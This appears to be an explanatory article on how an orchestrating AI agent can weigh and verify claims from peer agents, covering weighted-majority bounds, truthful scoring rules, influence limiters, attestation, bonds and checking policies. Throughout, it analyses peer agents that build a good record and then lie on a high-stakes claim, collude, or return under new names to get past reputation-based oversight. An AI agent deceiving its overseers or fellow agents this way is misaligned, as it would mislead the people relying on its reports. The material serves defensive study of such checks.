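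new M = γ × old M + η × c × φφᵀ

Here c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets the size of each update, and γ is a forgetting factor. The peer's score for a new question is φᵀMφ, which expands to a sum over past questions in which right answers add and wrong ones subtract. Each answer counts in proportion to the square of its question's similarity to the new one, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.81 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.01. Because the score is a sum and not an average, a peer can't get a perfect score in a related skill from one easy task, as happened in Xia and Wang's laundering attack, though many easy tasks might still add up.

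A second table, G, has an entry for each pair of peers. After each question, the system subtracts the group's average result from each peer's result, then multiplies the two differences for each pair. If peers 1 and 2 are right and peer 3 is wrong, their results are +1, +1 and −1, and the average is 1/3. The differences are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, so the entry for peers 1 and 2 rises and their entries with peer 3 fall.

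To choose an answer, the central model judges whether to trust each peer's response while the system adds a signal from that peer's M to the model's internal activations. The system then adjusts these judgments using G and picks the peer most likely to be right. It can also skip these judgments and either send the question to the peer with the highest score or weight each peer's vote by its score.

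Feng and colleagues trained the system with three small peers on 2,963 maths, reading and coding tasks, then tested it on 2,685 others. To simulate a change in reliability, they found the strongest peer on each dataset and swapped its correct answers with a weaker peer's wrong ones, in 50%, 70% or 90% of the cases where this was possible.

| Method | No swaps | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
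| Qwen3-0.6B alone as judge | 61.0% | 52.9% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.9% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone as judge | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| One beta score per peer | 51.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| Best single peer, known in hindsight | 55.7% | 62.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |

The smallest model made a large gain of 25 points at 90% swaps, but by then one peer was the best choice on most questions. Always following that peer would have given 75.8%, more than the smallest model scored with the memory and almost as much as the largest one did. The result without swaps is better evidence for Σ-Mem, because different peers were best at different tasks and a single score per peer did badly.

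At 50% swaps, the memory lowered accuracy for four of the five central models. Feng and colleagues say the drop faithfully reflects an ambiguous history and is not a failure. But a system that used an ambiguous history well would give it little weight, and should then be about as accurate as it is without one.

On 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks, Σ-Mem improved on the central model's own choices in 27 of 30 comparisons. Voting with the memory's scores reached about 61% accuracy, versus 59.1% for a simple majority. Nearly all of the gain came from one set of hard reasoning problems, where one peer scored 28.7% and the other two, which could outvote it, scored 10.7% and 12.8%. Accuracy also rose as the system received correctness labels for more of its past questions.

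Adding G to the competence records improved accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to three points. G is less suited to exposing shared errors. When all the peers are wrong together, which is when unanimity misleads, each one's result equals the average, so the event adds nothing to G. G also changes in the same way whether peers 1 and 2 are right and peer 3 is wrong, or the reverse. A high entry for peers 1 and 2 then makes trust in one raise trust in the other, whereas a guard against copying would give their agreement less weight.

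The experiments included no peers that colluded or chose when to lie. The swaps changed which peer was reliable, but they occurred at a constant rate throughout a shuffled sequence, so no peer built up a good record during the test and then became unreliable.

### What a joint log can reveal

An orchestrator that gives its peers the same questions can keep a joint log of which ones answered each question correctly. Over fifty questions, three independent peers with 90% accuracy would all get the same question wrong about 0.05 times on average. Three such peers that copy one source half the time would do so about 2.5 times, with only about a 7% chance of it never happening, so habitual copying is fairly easy to detect.

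The simplest correction is to treat the group's unanimous answers as if they came from one peer. If the three agreed on 43 of the fifty questions and were right on 41, the beta formula gives their agreement a reliability of 42/45, or 0.93, without assuming that the peers are independent. But this works only for groups that have answered many of the same questions, and a large network has far more possible groups than shared questions.

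Chen proves that the pairwise correlations in a joint log can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three peers are each wrong on 10% of questions, and each pair is wrong together on 1%, as they would be if their errors were independent. Their unanimous claims are always true if all three never fail together, but have a 0.986 probability of being true if all three fail together on that same 1%. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

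The average correlation between votes can fall as a group becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on up to 20% of their items, choosing items on which judges with a shared bias already favoured the other response. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although more of the majority decisions were wrong.

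The joint log of several peers can't be used to predict their first coordinated lie, just as one agent's log can't be used to predict that it will lie in a situation it hasn't yet met. If one party secretly runs three peers and has them answer separately and honestly until a chosen moment, their joint log up to then is no different from that of three independent peers. Nor can the log be used to predict a new shared error that involves no deception, such as one that occurs when all three peers start using the same faulty search tool.

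A 1% chance that the three peers have coordinated on a falsehood this time raises the probability that their unanimous claim is false from 0.14% to 1.5%, which is about eleven times as high. Their joint log would still look like that of three independent peers with excellent records.

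## Under what assumptions does weighting by record protect?

An orchestrator can limit how many lies it falls for over a long series of claims, even though no log can show in advance which peer is about to lie. Guarantees of this kind come from a branch of computer science called *learning from expert advice*. They hold however the peers behave, even if peers err at random, change without warning or conspire. But they ensure only that the orchestrator will do nearly as well as the best peer in its pool, without knowing at the start which peer that is.

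### Halving the weight of peers that err

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analysed a simple rule for yes-or-no claims. Every peer starts with a weight of 1. For each claim, the orchestrator adds up the weights on each side and accepts the side with the larger total. When it learns the right answer, it halves the weight of every peer that was wrong.

If there are N peers and the best of them makes m mistakes, the orchestrator's own number of mistakes, M, satisfies

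M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the orchestrator errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M. But the best peer alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that, so

(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

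Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N) ÷ log₂(4/3), and 1 ÷ log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

If the best of ten peers makes five mistakes, the formula gives 2.41 × (5 + 3.32), so the orchestrator makes at most 20 mistakes. This limit is the same for a hundred claims or a million, and it holds even if one attacker runs the other nine peers and can see all the weights. If five of the ten peers each make at most five mistakes, the limit falls to 14.

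The rule also limits a peer that builds up trust and then lies, because that peer can mislead the orchestrator only until it has made about as many mistakes as the others. Suppose one peer has made no mistakes and the other nine have made ten each. The first has a weight of 1, and the nine have a combined weight of 9/1024. If the first peer now lies on every claim while the other nine tell the truth, the orchestrator believes seven lies before it starts believing the nine.

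Cutting weights by 10% instead of half changes the limit for ten peers to about 2.05m + 45. That is worse if the best peer makes five mistakes (55 instead of 20) but better if it makes 1,000 (2,099 instead of 2,417).

*Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains that no deterministic rule of this kind can get the multiple of m below 2. This is because, if one peer always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", an opponent who can predict the orchestrator's answer can make it wrong every time, while one of the two peers is wrong at most half the time.

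### Following a peer at random

The orchestrator can avoid this by being unpredictable. In Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version, it picks one peer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. Researchers measure the result by its *regret*, which here means the orchestrator's expected number of mistakes minus the best peer's number. If each mistake multiplies a peer's weight by a suitable factor slightly below 1, then after T claims

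regret ≤ √(T × ln N ÷ 2)

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For ten peers, the theorem gives the following limits.

| Claims | Limit on regret | Per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.1% |

If the best peer is wrong on 500 of 10,000 claims, the orchestrator should expect to be wrong on at most 607, which is 107 more. The right factor depends on T. An orchestrator that doesn't know T in advance can use a factor that moves closer to 1 over time. For that method, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that the limit on expected extra errors is √(T ln N), or 152 here. According to *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020), no method can beat the first limit when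 T and N are both very large.

The number of peers has little effect on the limit. If an attacker adds Sybil identities until there are a million peers, the limit for 10,000 claims rises only from 107 to 263. This is much better protection than an average of ratings offers, because the feedback reduces an identity's weight when its own claim turns out to be false, however much the others praise it.

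### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if the orchestrator is guaranteed to make no more than 20 mistakes, any particular claim could be one it gets wrong. This is true of the next claim even after a thousand correct answers.

Weighting by record also gives little protection if all the peers are bad. When the best of ten peers is wrong 40% of the time, the randomised rule keeps the orchestrator's expected error rate below about 41% over 10,000 claims, which is close to the theoretical guarantee but too high to be useful. The halving rule's limit is even weaker, because once the best peer is wrong more than about 21% of the time, the limit is higher than the error rate expected from flipping a coin.

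For an orchestrator, the most serious gap is the theorem's assumption that the loss on any claim lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that one of the 10,000 claims, about whether it is safe to delete the backups, is worth 1,000 ordinary ones. If losses can be as large as 1,000, the limit on regret also grows 1,000-fold, to about 107,000. But the orchestrator can't lose more than 10,999 in total, so this limit rules nothing out. Redoing the proof with each claim's actual stake gives a tighter limit of about 1,078, which still allows the orchestrator to lose the full 1,000 on the backup claim.

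A strategic peer could make this happen. Suppose nine honest peers are each right 95% of the time, while a tenth is right on all 9,999 ordinary claims and then lies about the backups. Each error reduces a peer's weight by about 4%, so by the last claim the tenth peer has nearly all the weight and the orchestrator follows it. The orchestrator makes about 55 mistakes, well within the limit of 108 (the best peer's one mistake plus 107). But its total loss is about 1,054, whereas following any one honest peer throughout would have led to an average loss of about 550.

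The orchestrator can sometimes divide a large decision into small ones. If it releases a software update to one customer at a time and learns the result before releasing it to the next, a false claim that the update is safe harms only one customer, and the guarantee applies again. It can't do this with a decision that is irreversible and must be made all at once.

### When peers want more weight

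The guarantee compares the orchestrator with the best peer's *reports*. If peers distort their reports to gain weight, even the best reports may be much worse than what the peers know.

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies peers that report probabilities and want as much weight as possible. Its motivating example is FiveThirtyEight, a polling site whose public ratings of pollsters can affect their future income.

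Whether such a peer reports honestly depends on how the orchestrator measures errors. Suppose a peer thinks there is a 70% chance that a library has a flaw, and the orchestrator reduces the peer's weight in proportion to the distance between its report and the outcome (1 if the flaw exists, 0 if not). Reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.3, so the peer exaggerates. If the penalty is instead the square of the distance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and still 0.3 for reporting 100%, so the peer does better by reporting what it believes.

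A *proper scoring rule* gives an honest report the best expected score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that peers have a reason to report honestly if and only if the rule for updating their weights is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, colluding peers also can't raise their total expected weight by misreporting together.

Exaggeration can hide useful information. If one peer believes there is a 49% chance of a flaw and another is certain there is one, their beliefs together clearly favour a flaw. But under the simple distance penalty they report 0% and 100%, which is a tie. The table below shows how much this can matter in the long run when the orchestrator's own loss is also a simple distance. Each figure is a multiple of the loss the best peer would have had by reporting its true beliefs.

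| Peers and rule | Deterministic answer | Randomised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peers, standard rule | at most 2 | at most 1 |
| Selfish peers, standard rule | can reach 4 | – |
| Selfish peers, best truthful rule they found | at most 3.41 | at most 2.62 |

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also show that, with selfish peers and this measure of loss, no rule satisfying some mild technical conditions can bring the regret per claim to zero. These are worst-case results. In their simulations, the truthful rules did substantially better than the standard one. If the orchestrator measures its loss by squared distance, the standard rule is already truthful, so the problem disappears.

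But the incentive to misreport returns if peers care about their *share* of the total weight, which may be more realistic. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one peer thinks a "yes" is 50% likely and all the others report 0%. If the answer is "yes", the others lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first peer has kept becomes a larger share. The first peer therefore gains by reporting a chance of "yes" above 50%. With ten peers and a steep penalty (a learning rate of 0.5), its best report is about 62%, even though this raises its expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%.

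Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive with a different update:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

The average weights each peer's loss by its share, and η is the learning rate. A peer's new share now falls linearly as its own loss rises, so it maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss. When the loss is squared distance, it does this by reporting honestly. Regret is at most 2√(T ln N), or about 303 for ten peers and 10,000 claims, compared with a limit of 107 for the standard rule. On forecasts of 267 American football games, the rule did almost exactly as well as a similar rule that doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is a peer's best strategy.

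An orchestrator often gets an answer only from the peer it chose, because each query costs money. Freeman and colleagues have a truthful rule for this case, but with ten peers and 10,000 claims it limits regret only to about 6,650, which is hardly a restriction. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) confirms that the rule's regret grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T in the worst case. On the football forecasts, the rule did much better than its limit suggests.

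These rules are truthful only for peers that care solely about their influence on the next claim. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule with vanishing regret per claim that is exactly truthful for peers that plan ahead. For each past claim, the rule picks one peer at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises with its loss on that claim. The orchestrator follows the peer with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next claim.

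The proof assumes that each peer regards the claims as independent. Regret grows roughly as √(TN), where T is the number of claims and N the number of peers, so it now depends heavily on how many peers there are. With a million identities and 10,000 claims, √(TN) is 100,000, ten times the number of claims. This rule therefore loses the standard rule's protection against Sybil identities.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) has language models stake their weight on their predictions. It proves a limit on regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but the proof also assumes that the models don't misreport strategically. The paper describes a trade-off between a tight limit and truthfulness.

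Even the truthful rules assume that a peer wants only influence over the orchestrator, so the incentive condition for strategic peers still applies. If a peer would gain more from deleted backups than from all its future influence, none of these rules gives it a reason to be honest about the backups.

### A peer that wants the orchestrator to fail

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) drops that assumption. The orchestrator has two peers. The honest peer is right with probability μ on each claim. The malicious peer always knows the right answer and tries to maximize the orchestrator's loss. The orchestrator predicts the weighted average of their answers, and each mistake a peer makes multiplies its weight by a fixed factor.

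If the orchestrator ignored the malicious peer, it would lose 1 − μ per claim, or 0.10 if μ is 0.9. Earlier work showed that a malicious peer that plans all its lies in advance can't push the long-run average loss above that level. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a malicious peer that reacts to events can push it higher, but never above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here.

In their example of such a strategy, each mistake halves a peer's weight, and the two peers start with equal shares. The malicious peer lies. If the honest peer is right, the malicious peer's share falls to 1/3. The malicious peer then tells the truth until the honest peer makes a mistake, which restores the malicious peer's share to 1/2, and then it lies again. It lies on only about one claim in ten, but the orchestrator's average loss rises from 0.10 to 0.115.

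This is consistent with the earlier limit on regret, which requires a penalty suited to the number of claims. A fixed penalty is too harsh for a very long series. Bayraktar and colleagues show that if the penalty for a mistake shrinks over time, in proportion to 1/√t, the malicious peer can't keep the long-run average above 1 − μ. But an orchestrator that penalises each new mistake less than the last will be slow to notice when a good peer becomes bad. This drawback doesn't appear in their model because its honest peer never changes.

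### Limiting influence before a peer has earned it

In all of these rules, a newcomer starts with a full share of weight and loses it by making mistakes. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) instead proposes an *influence limiter*, which gives each newcomer a tiny amount of influence and lets it earn more.

They designed it for sites that recommend books or films. The system predicts how much a particular user will like an item, and each new rating of the item moves the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system calculates whether each rater moved the prediction towards the user's own rating or away from it. It adds any improvement to the rater's credit and subtracts any harm. On the next item, the system limits the rater's influence so that the rater can do no more harm than its credit plus a small starting allowance.

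An orchestrator could apply the same idea to the probability that a library has a flaw. Suppose its estimate is 0.5, a newcomer's report would move it to 0.9, and the newcomer's allowance is 0.001. The error is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it doesn't. If there were no flaw, the full move would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.81, far more than the allowance permits, so the limiter lets the estimate move only to about 0.501. If the flaw turns out to exist, the newcomer's allowance grows by about 0.001, which doubles it. After about ten correct reports of this kind, the newcomer has nearly full influence.

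Each identity can therefore do net harm of at most its starting allowance. If the allowance is c/n, an attacker with n identities can do total net harm of at most c, where the designer chooses c. This limit doesn't depend on how many raters are honest, whereas Cairn's scores failed once slanderers approached half of all raters. A rater that wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

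This protection requires the system to ignore much of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c). In the library example, protecting against 1,000 times as many identities with the same c would make the allowance 1,000 times smaller, and an honest newcomer would need about ten more correct reports to reach full influence. Resnick and Sami also prove that any system with the same protection must discard a similar amount in the worst case. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities, because it would have to ignore everyone.

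Measuring each peer's contribution by how far it moves the prediction also makes it harder to build a reputation by copying others or by answering questions that earlier peers have settled. A peer that repeats what others have said barely moves the prediction, so it earns almost no credit. However, a peer that answers first can still earn credit for easy answers.

The limiter restricts net harm over all items, not harm on any single one. A peer that earns 5 units of credit by being helpful can later do 5 units of harm without exceeding its limit. If the orchestrator multiplied each error by the amount at stake, that peer could do at most about 5 units of harm on a claim worth 1,000, which is much better protection than the regret bound gives. But an honest peer with the same credit would then have almost no influence on that claim, where the orchestrator most needed help. Resnick and Sami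 also count only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker might do further harm by misleading the system about later items.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss to each honest user doesn't depend on the number of users.

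### What happens when an assumption fails

All of these methods assume good feedback. If the orchestrator never learns that a claim was false, the peer keeps its weight, and the limit covers only the mistakes that are discovered. In the worst case, even occasional marking errors can lead the orchestrator to make many more mistakes. In the example with ten peers and a limit of 20, ten wrong marks could raise the best peer's apparent mistakes from five to 15. The orchestrator could then make 44 apparent mistakes and up to ten more that the wrong marks hide, for a total of 54. Truthfulness also depends on feedback. *WOMAC* (2025) shows that prediction contests that pick the best-scoring expert encourage honesty under a wide range of beliefs if they score experts against the truth, and argues that the scoring method determines whether a contest encourages honesty.

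The guarantee holds however often peers change their behaviour, but it is worth little unless one peer is good over the whole series. Where the best peer changes from time to time, Littlestone and Warmuth use a variant that stops halving a weight once it is a small enough fraction of the total, so a peer that has done badly can recover quickly when it improves. Each change of best peer adds a number of mistakes proportional to log N. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) also gives limits on regret that grow with the number of changes.

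The rules also assume that peers keep their names. A liar that returns under a new name gets back a starting weight of 1, which may be far more than honest peers have left after ordinary mistakes. Smaller starting weights for later names would help. Littlestone and Warmuth use such weights for an endless list of peers, giving the i-th peer 1/(i(i + 1)) so that the weights never total more than 1. With halving, a good peer that makes five mistakes then limits the orchestrator to 16 mistakes if it is first on the list and 62 if it is thousandth. Like other penalties on newcomers, this reduces how much the orchestrator benefits from a good peer that registered late.

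The table shows which guarantee depends on each assumption. "Mistake and regret limits" are those for weighted majority and its randomised version, and "log-odds weights" are the optimal voting weights for independent peers.

| Assumption | Which guarantee needs it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and true outcome feedback | All of them | Liars keep their weight until the outcome arrives, and wrong marks can reward the wrong peers |
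| Bounded stakes | Mistake and regret limits; the influence limiter too, unless it counts errors by what is at stake | One lie can cost more than thousands of good answers gained |
| At least one good peer | Mistake and regret limits, including the truthful versions, but not the influence limiter's limit on harm | The limit still holds, but it permits at least as many mistakes as the best of the bad peers makes |
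| Stable behaviour | Beta estimates and log-odds weights; mistake and regret limits need only one peer that stays good | Old accuracy no longer predicts new accuracy, and each change of best peer adds mistakes |
| Same kind of task | Beta estimates and log-odds weights; the other limits still hold, but compare the orchestrator with one peer across all tasks | Reputation laundering becomes possible, and the best all-round peer may be poor at the task in question |
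| Lasting identity | All of them, though the influence limiter can tolerate a planned number of fake names | Liars return with a fresh starting weight or allowance |
| Independent errors | Log-odds weights only | Agreement looks like much stronger evidence than it is |

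## What can establish a claim when the record cannot?

Even when all its assumptions hold, weighting by record allows the orchestrator some mistakes, and its judgment of the next claim may be one of them. To find out whether this library has the flaw, the orchestrator needs *claim-level evidence*, which bears on the claim itself and not only on who made it.

### Running the work again

Suppose peer A reports that the library crashes when it reads a certain malformed file, and attaches the file. The orchestrator can open the file in an isolated copy of the library and see whether it crashes. If it does, the flaw exists regardless of A's record.

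The opposite claim, that the code won't crash, is harder to settle, because a crash may need an input that nobody has tried. The orchestrator could repeat B's search for flaws, but if it uses the same data, any error in the data will affect both searches. It can also work out the answer from scratch. Zhou and colleagues' models did this before reading their peers' answers, but Gemini still gave up many correct answers after reading them.

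A correct check can also go out of date before the orchestrator acts on it. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real database. In 36 runs, a second program changed the database after the last check, just before the agent acted. Every method that relied only on language models' earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe actions.

A guard that tested the whole safety condition in the same database transaction as the action let through no unsafe actions in 216 runs. A partial guard that didn't check approvals missed recent revocations. Even a complete guard can test only what the database records.

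### Proofs that a program can check

For some claims, a peer can supply a proof in a formal language, and a small program can check every step. The check may take seconds even if the proof took days to find. If the proof passes, the orchestrator can accept the result even from a peer with no record.

A proof establishes only the statement it proves. A proof that a function never reads past the end of its memory does not show whether the function leaks passwords. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment", since an agent can prove that it followed a harmful policy exactly.

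Many claims, such as a forecast that a supplier will deliver on time, have no useful formal version. Formal checking also has limits when a claim is about a group of agents. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), if the members can't see one another's internal state but remember everything they observe, checking what the group can jointly bring about is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

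### Tracing a claim to its source

If a peer cites a document, the orchestrator can open it and see whether it supports the claim. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes similar links for commerce, where a claim of payment can point to a blockchain transaction and a claim of delivery can point to a signed receipt. Hardly any ratings in the ERC-8004 registry include such evidence.

Tracing a claim to its source exposes invented citations and misquotations, but the source itself can be wrong. Tracing can also reveal that several peers relied on one source, which may not be clear from their answers alone. Zheng and colleagues cite a proof by Bara that an orchestrator can't distinguish separate confirmations from copies of a single piece of evidence if it sees only reports.

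### A source with separate access to the facts

If the source may be wrong, the orchestrator can consult another that gets its information differently. Zheng and colleagues compared this with the more familiar step of asking a second model. Their agents proposed actions such as restarting jobs, changing access rights and deleting files, often based on outdated data.

One small model checked each proposed action against the data the agent had used. A second check used a different model, a different data source, both or neither, and an action went ahead only if both checks approved it. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe actions that passed.

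| Second check | Same source | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A separate source helped much more than a different model. When only the shared data was out of date, a different model reading that data still left 81.7% of unsafe actions approved. A different model reading the separate source cut this to 7.3%. When every source was out of date, even the best combination approved 41.4%.

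However, the first model wrongly rejected more safe actions when it read the separate source (26.5%) than when it read the shared data (12.1%).

The researchers chose how often each kind of fault occurred, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The ranking also failed to carry over to questions about financial tables. A second source is of little use to a checker that can't interpret it. One of the small models approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, and the other rejected everything.

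### Who sent it and what code ran

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. *Attestation* provides evidence about the software behind the message. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) distinguishes credentials, which prove an agent's identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of what the agent runs on.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. The peer runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the machine that the processor shields even from the operating system. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code it loads. The orchestrator sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the fingerprint and the number together, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The orchestrator then compares the fingerprint with that of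 the approved version. Because the number is new each time, the peer cannot reuse an old signed fingerprint.

The program can add a fingerprint of its input and output. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), anyone who knows the program's code can then confirm that this program produced this output from this input. If the fingerprint covers the model as well as the surrounding code, an operator can't secretly substitute a cheaper model while keeping the trusted name.

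Attestation does not make a program's output true. If an attested peer invents a citation, the attestation is still accurate, because the approved program did produce it. A program that deceives only under certain conditions also has the same fingerprint before and after those conditions arise, so checking the fingerprint will not reveal when it starts deceiving.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that an agent with proprietary code can use attestation to prove that particular code ran, but attestation alone can't show that the code is safe. It suggests having a language model inspect the code inside the protected environment and tying the model's verdict to the code's fingerprint. The orchestrator then has to decide whether to trust that model.

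The hardware can fail too. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD environments by placing a device between the processor and its memory. They could also obtain keys that compromise attestation for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but that requirement offers little protection if the peer's operator owns it, because the operator is the party that the attestation is supposed to constrain.

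### Random checks and bonds

A *bond* is a deposit that a peer forfeits if it cheats. It can give the peer a reason to tell the truth about the library, but it isn't evidence about the library itself.

Suppose a successful lie is worth G to the peer and the orchestrator checks each claim with probability q. If it catches the lie, the peer gains nothing and pays a penalty F. On average, the peer gains (1 − q)G from lying and loses qF, so lying doesn't pay if

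qF > (1 − q)G

With G = 100 and q = 0.1, F must exceed 900. Checking half of all claims would reduce the required penalty to 100, while checking one in 100 would raise it to 9,900.

The condition assumes that every check on a lie detects it. If only half of them do, q is effectively 0.05 and the penalty F must exceed 1,900. If every check works but the peer keeps its gain when caught, the condition becomes qF > G, and F must exceed 1,000.

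The peer must also be able to pay. If it has only 500 to lose, a lie worth 100 earns it 40 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), and the orchestrator would have to check more than one claim in six to make lying unprofitable. A deposit ensures that the peer can pay, but the orchestrator can't infer from it how much a lie is worth to the peer. The checks must also be unpredictable, or the peer will lie only when it expects no check.

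Large penalties hurt honest peers as well. A peer that is wrong 5% of the time and faces a check on one claim in ten would lose 900 on one claim in 200, an average of 4.5 per claim. According to Hu and Rong, penalising accidents may drive honest peers away, but penalising only deliberate lies leaves carelessness unpunished. They add that bonds work poorly against an attacker willing to lose the money to do damage.

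### Deciding what to check

Checking everything would often cost more than it saves. An orchestrator can use a peer's record to decide where its checks should go. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c the cost of a check that settles the matter. Acting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Checking costs c and avoids that loss, so the orchestrator should check when

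(1 − p)L > c

At p = 0.95 and c = 1, the agent should check any claim that would cause a loss of more than 20 if false. The threshold rises to 100 for a peer with p = 0.99 and falls to 2 for an unknown peer with p = 0.5. The agent can therefore skip more checks on a peer with a good record, but should still check that peer's claims when the possible loss is large.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) covers the case where the checker can make mistakes. If the peer is right 95% of the time and the checker 90%, a claim that the checker confirms still has about a 0.6% chance of being false.

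If acting on a false claim would cost 500, checking first has an expected cost of 4.2, compared with 5 for abandoning the job and 25 for acting unchecked. If it would cost 1,000, acting on even a confirmed claim has an expected cost of 5.8, which is more than the 5 for abandoning the job. The orchestrator should then abandon the job whatever the checker reports, so this check is not worth paying for and only a more accurate one could help.

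An orchestrator can also combine a check that uses few resources with one that uses more. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on the first check's score. The orchestrator accepts claims that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the second check only on claims in between.

Language models don't always judge well when a check is worthwhile. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated scenarios in which exact calculation identifies the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of them. But in 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, six of the seven models repeatedly bought one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would not have helped even if they had been free,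 because no result could have improved the later decisions. The models sometimes skipped useful tests as well.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) found that models respond to a good record. In a survival game where checking a teammate's work costs a coin and acting on a wrong answer can be fatal, four of six models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks when a teammate was consistently reliable than when they had no memory of earlier games. The model that never learned to trust did badly, but the rules favoured quick decisions. The game eliminated an agent at random whenever nobody acted, and this penalty caused 99% of that model's deaths. The teammate also followed a script, so it couldn't exploit the drop in checking.

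### Why the average misleads for costly claims

The checking condition requires knowing the chance that this particular claim is true, but a record usually gives an average over many claims. That average may be close enough for an honest peer whose errors are unrelated to the stakes. But a strategic peer lies when it has the most to gain, which is often when a false claim would do the orchestrator the most harm.

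Suppose that 990 of a peer's 1,000 claims are about small matters, and 99% of these are true. The other ten are about decisions worth 1,000 each, and the peer lies on half of them. Overall, about 98.5% of its claims are true. From that average, the orchestrator calculates an expected loss of 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 on a claim about one of the large decisions. If a check costs 20, it doesn't check, although the real expected loss is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.

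A separate record for high-stakes claims would be a better guide, but it would be short. In this example, skipping the check makes sense only if p is above 0.98. Establishing that at 95% confidence would take about 150 high-stakes claims without an error, and even those wouldn't rule out that the peer was waiting to lie until it had more to gain.

An orchestrator could instead check every claim above a certain stake, whatever the peer's record. But a peer that knows the threshold is 20 can still lie about claims worth 19. Random checks backed by a fairly small bond can cover these smaller claims. If a lie about one of them is worth at most 10 to the peer and the orchestrator checks one claim in ten, a penalty of just over 90 is enough to deter it.

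### Designs that raise checking with risk

*AgentReputation*, published in May 2026, proposes a marketplace where, roughly, each entry in an agent's record states how someone checked the work and how strong that method is. Static analysis of code ranks below automated tests, and expert adversarial review ranks highest. A *policy engine* uses the record to choose agents, set their access and deposits, and require stricter checks as risk and uncertainty grow.

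In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 30 security tasks with 85% success under expert review. The system ranks the second agent higher and has experts review the new audit too.

That review is essential because relying on the audit unchecked has an expected loss of $1.5 million, if 85% is the chance that the audit is sound and a bad audit would lose the whole $10 million. However, *AgentReputation* only ranks methods of checking and doesn't say how to measure their strength, so the engine can't yet calculate how many automated tests are worth one expert review.

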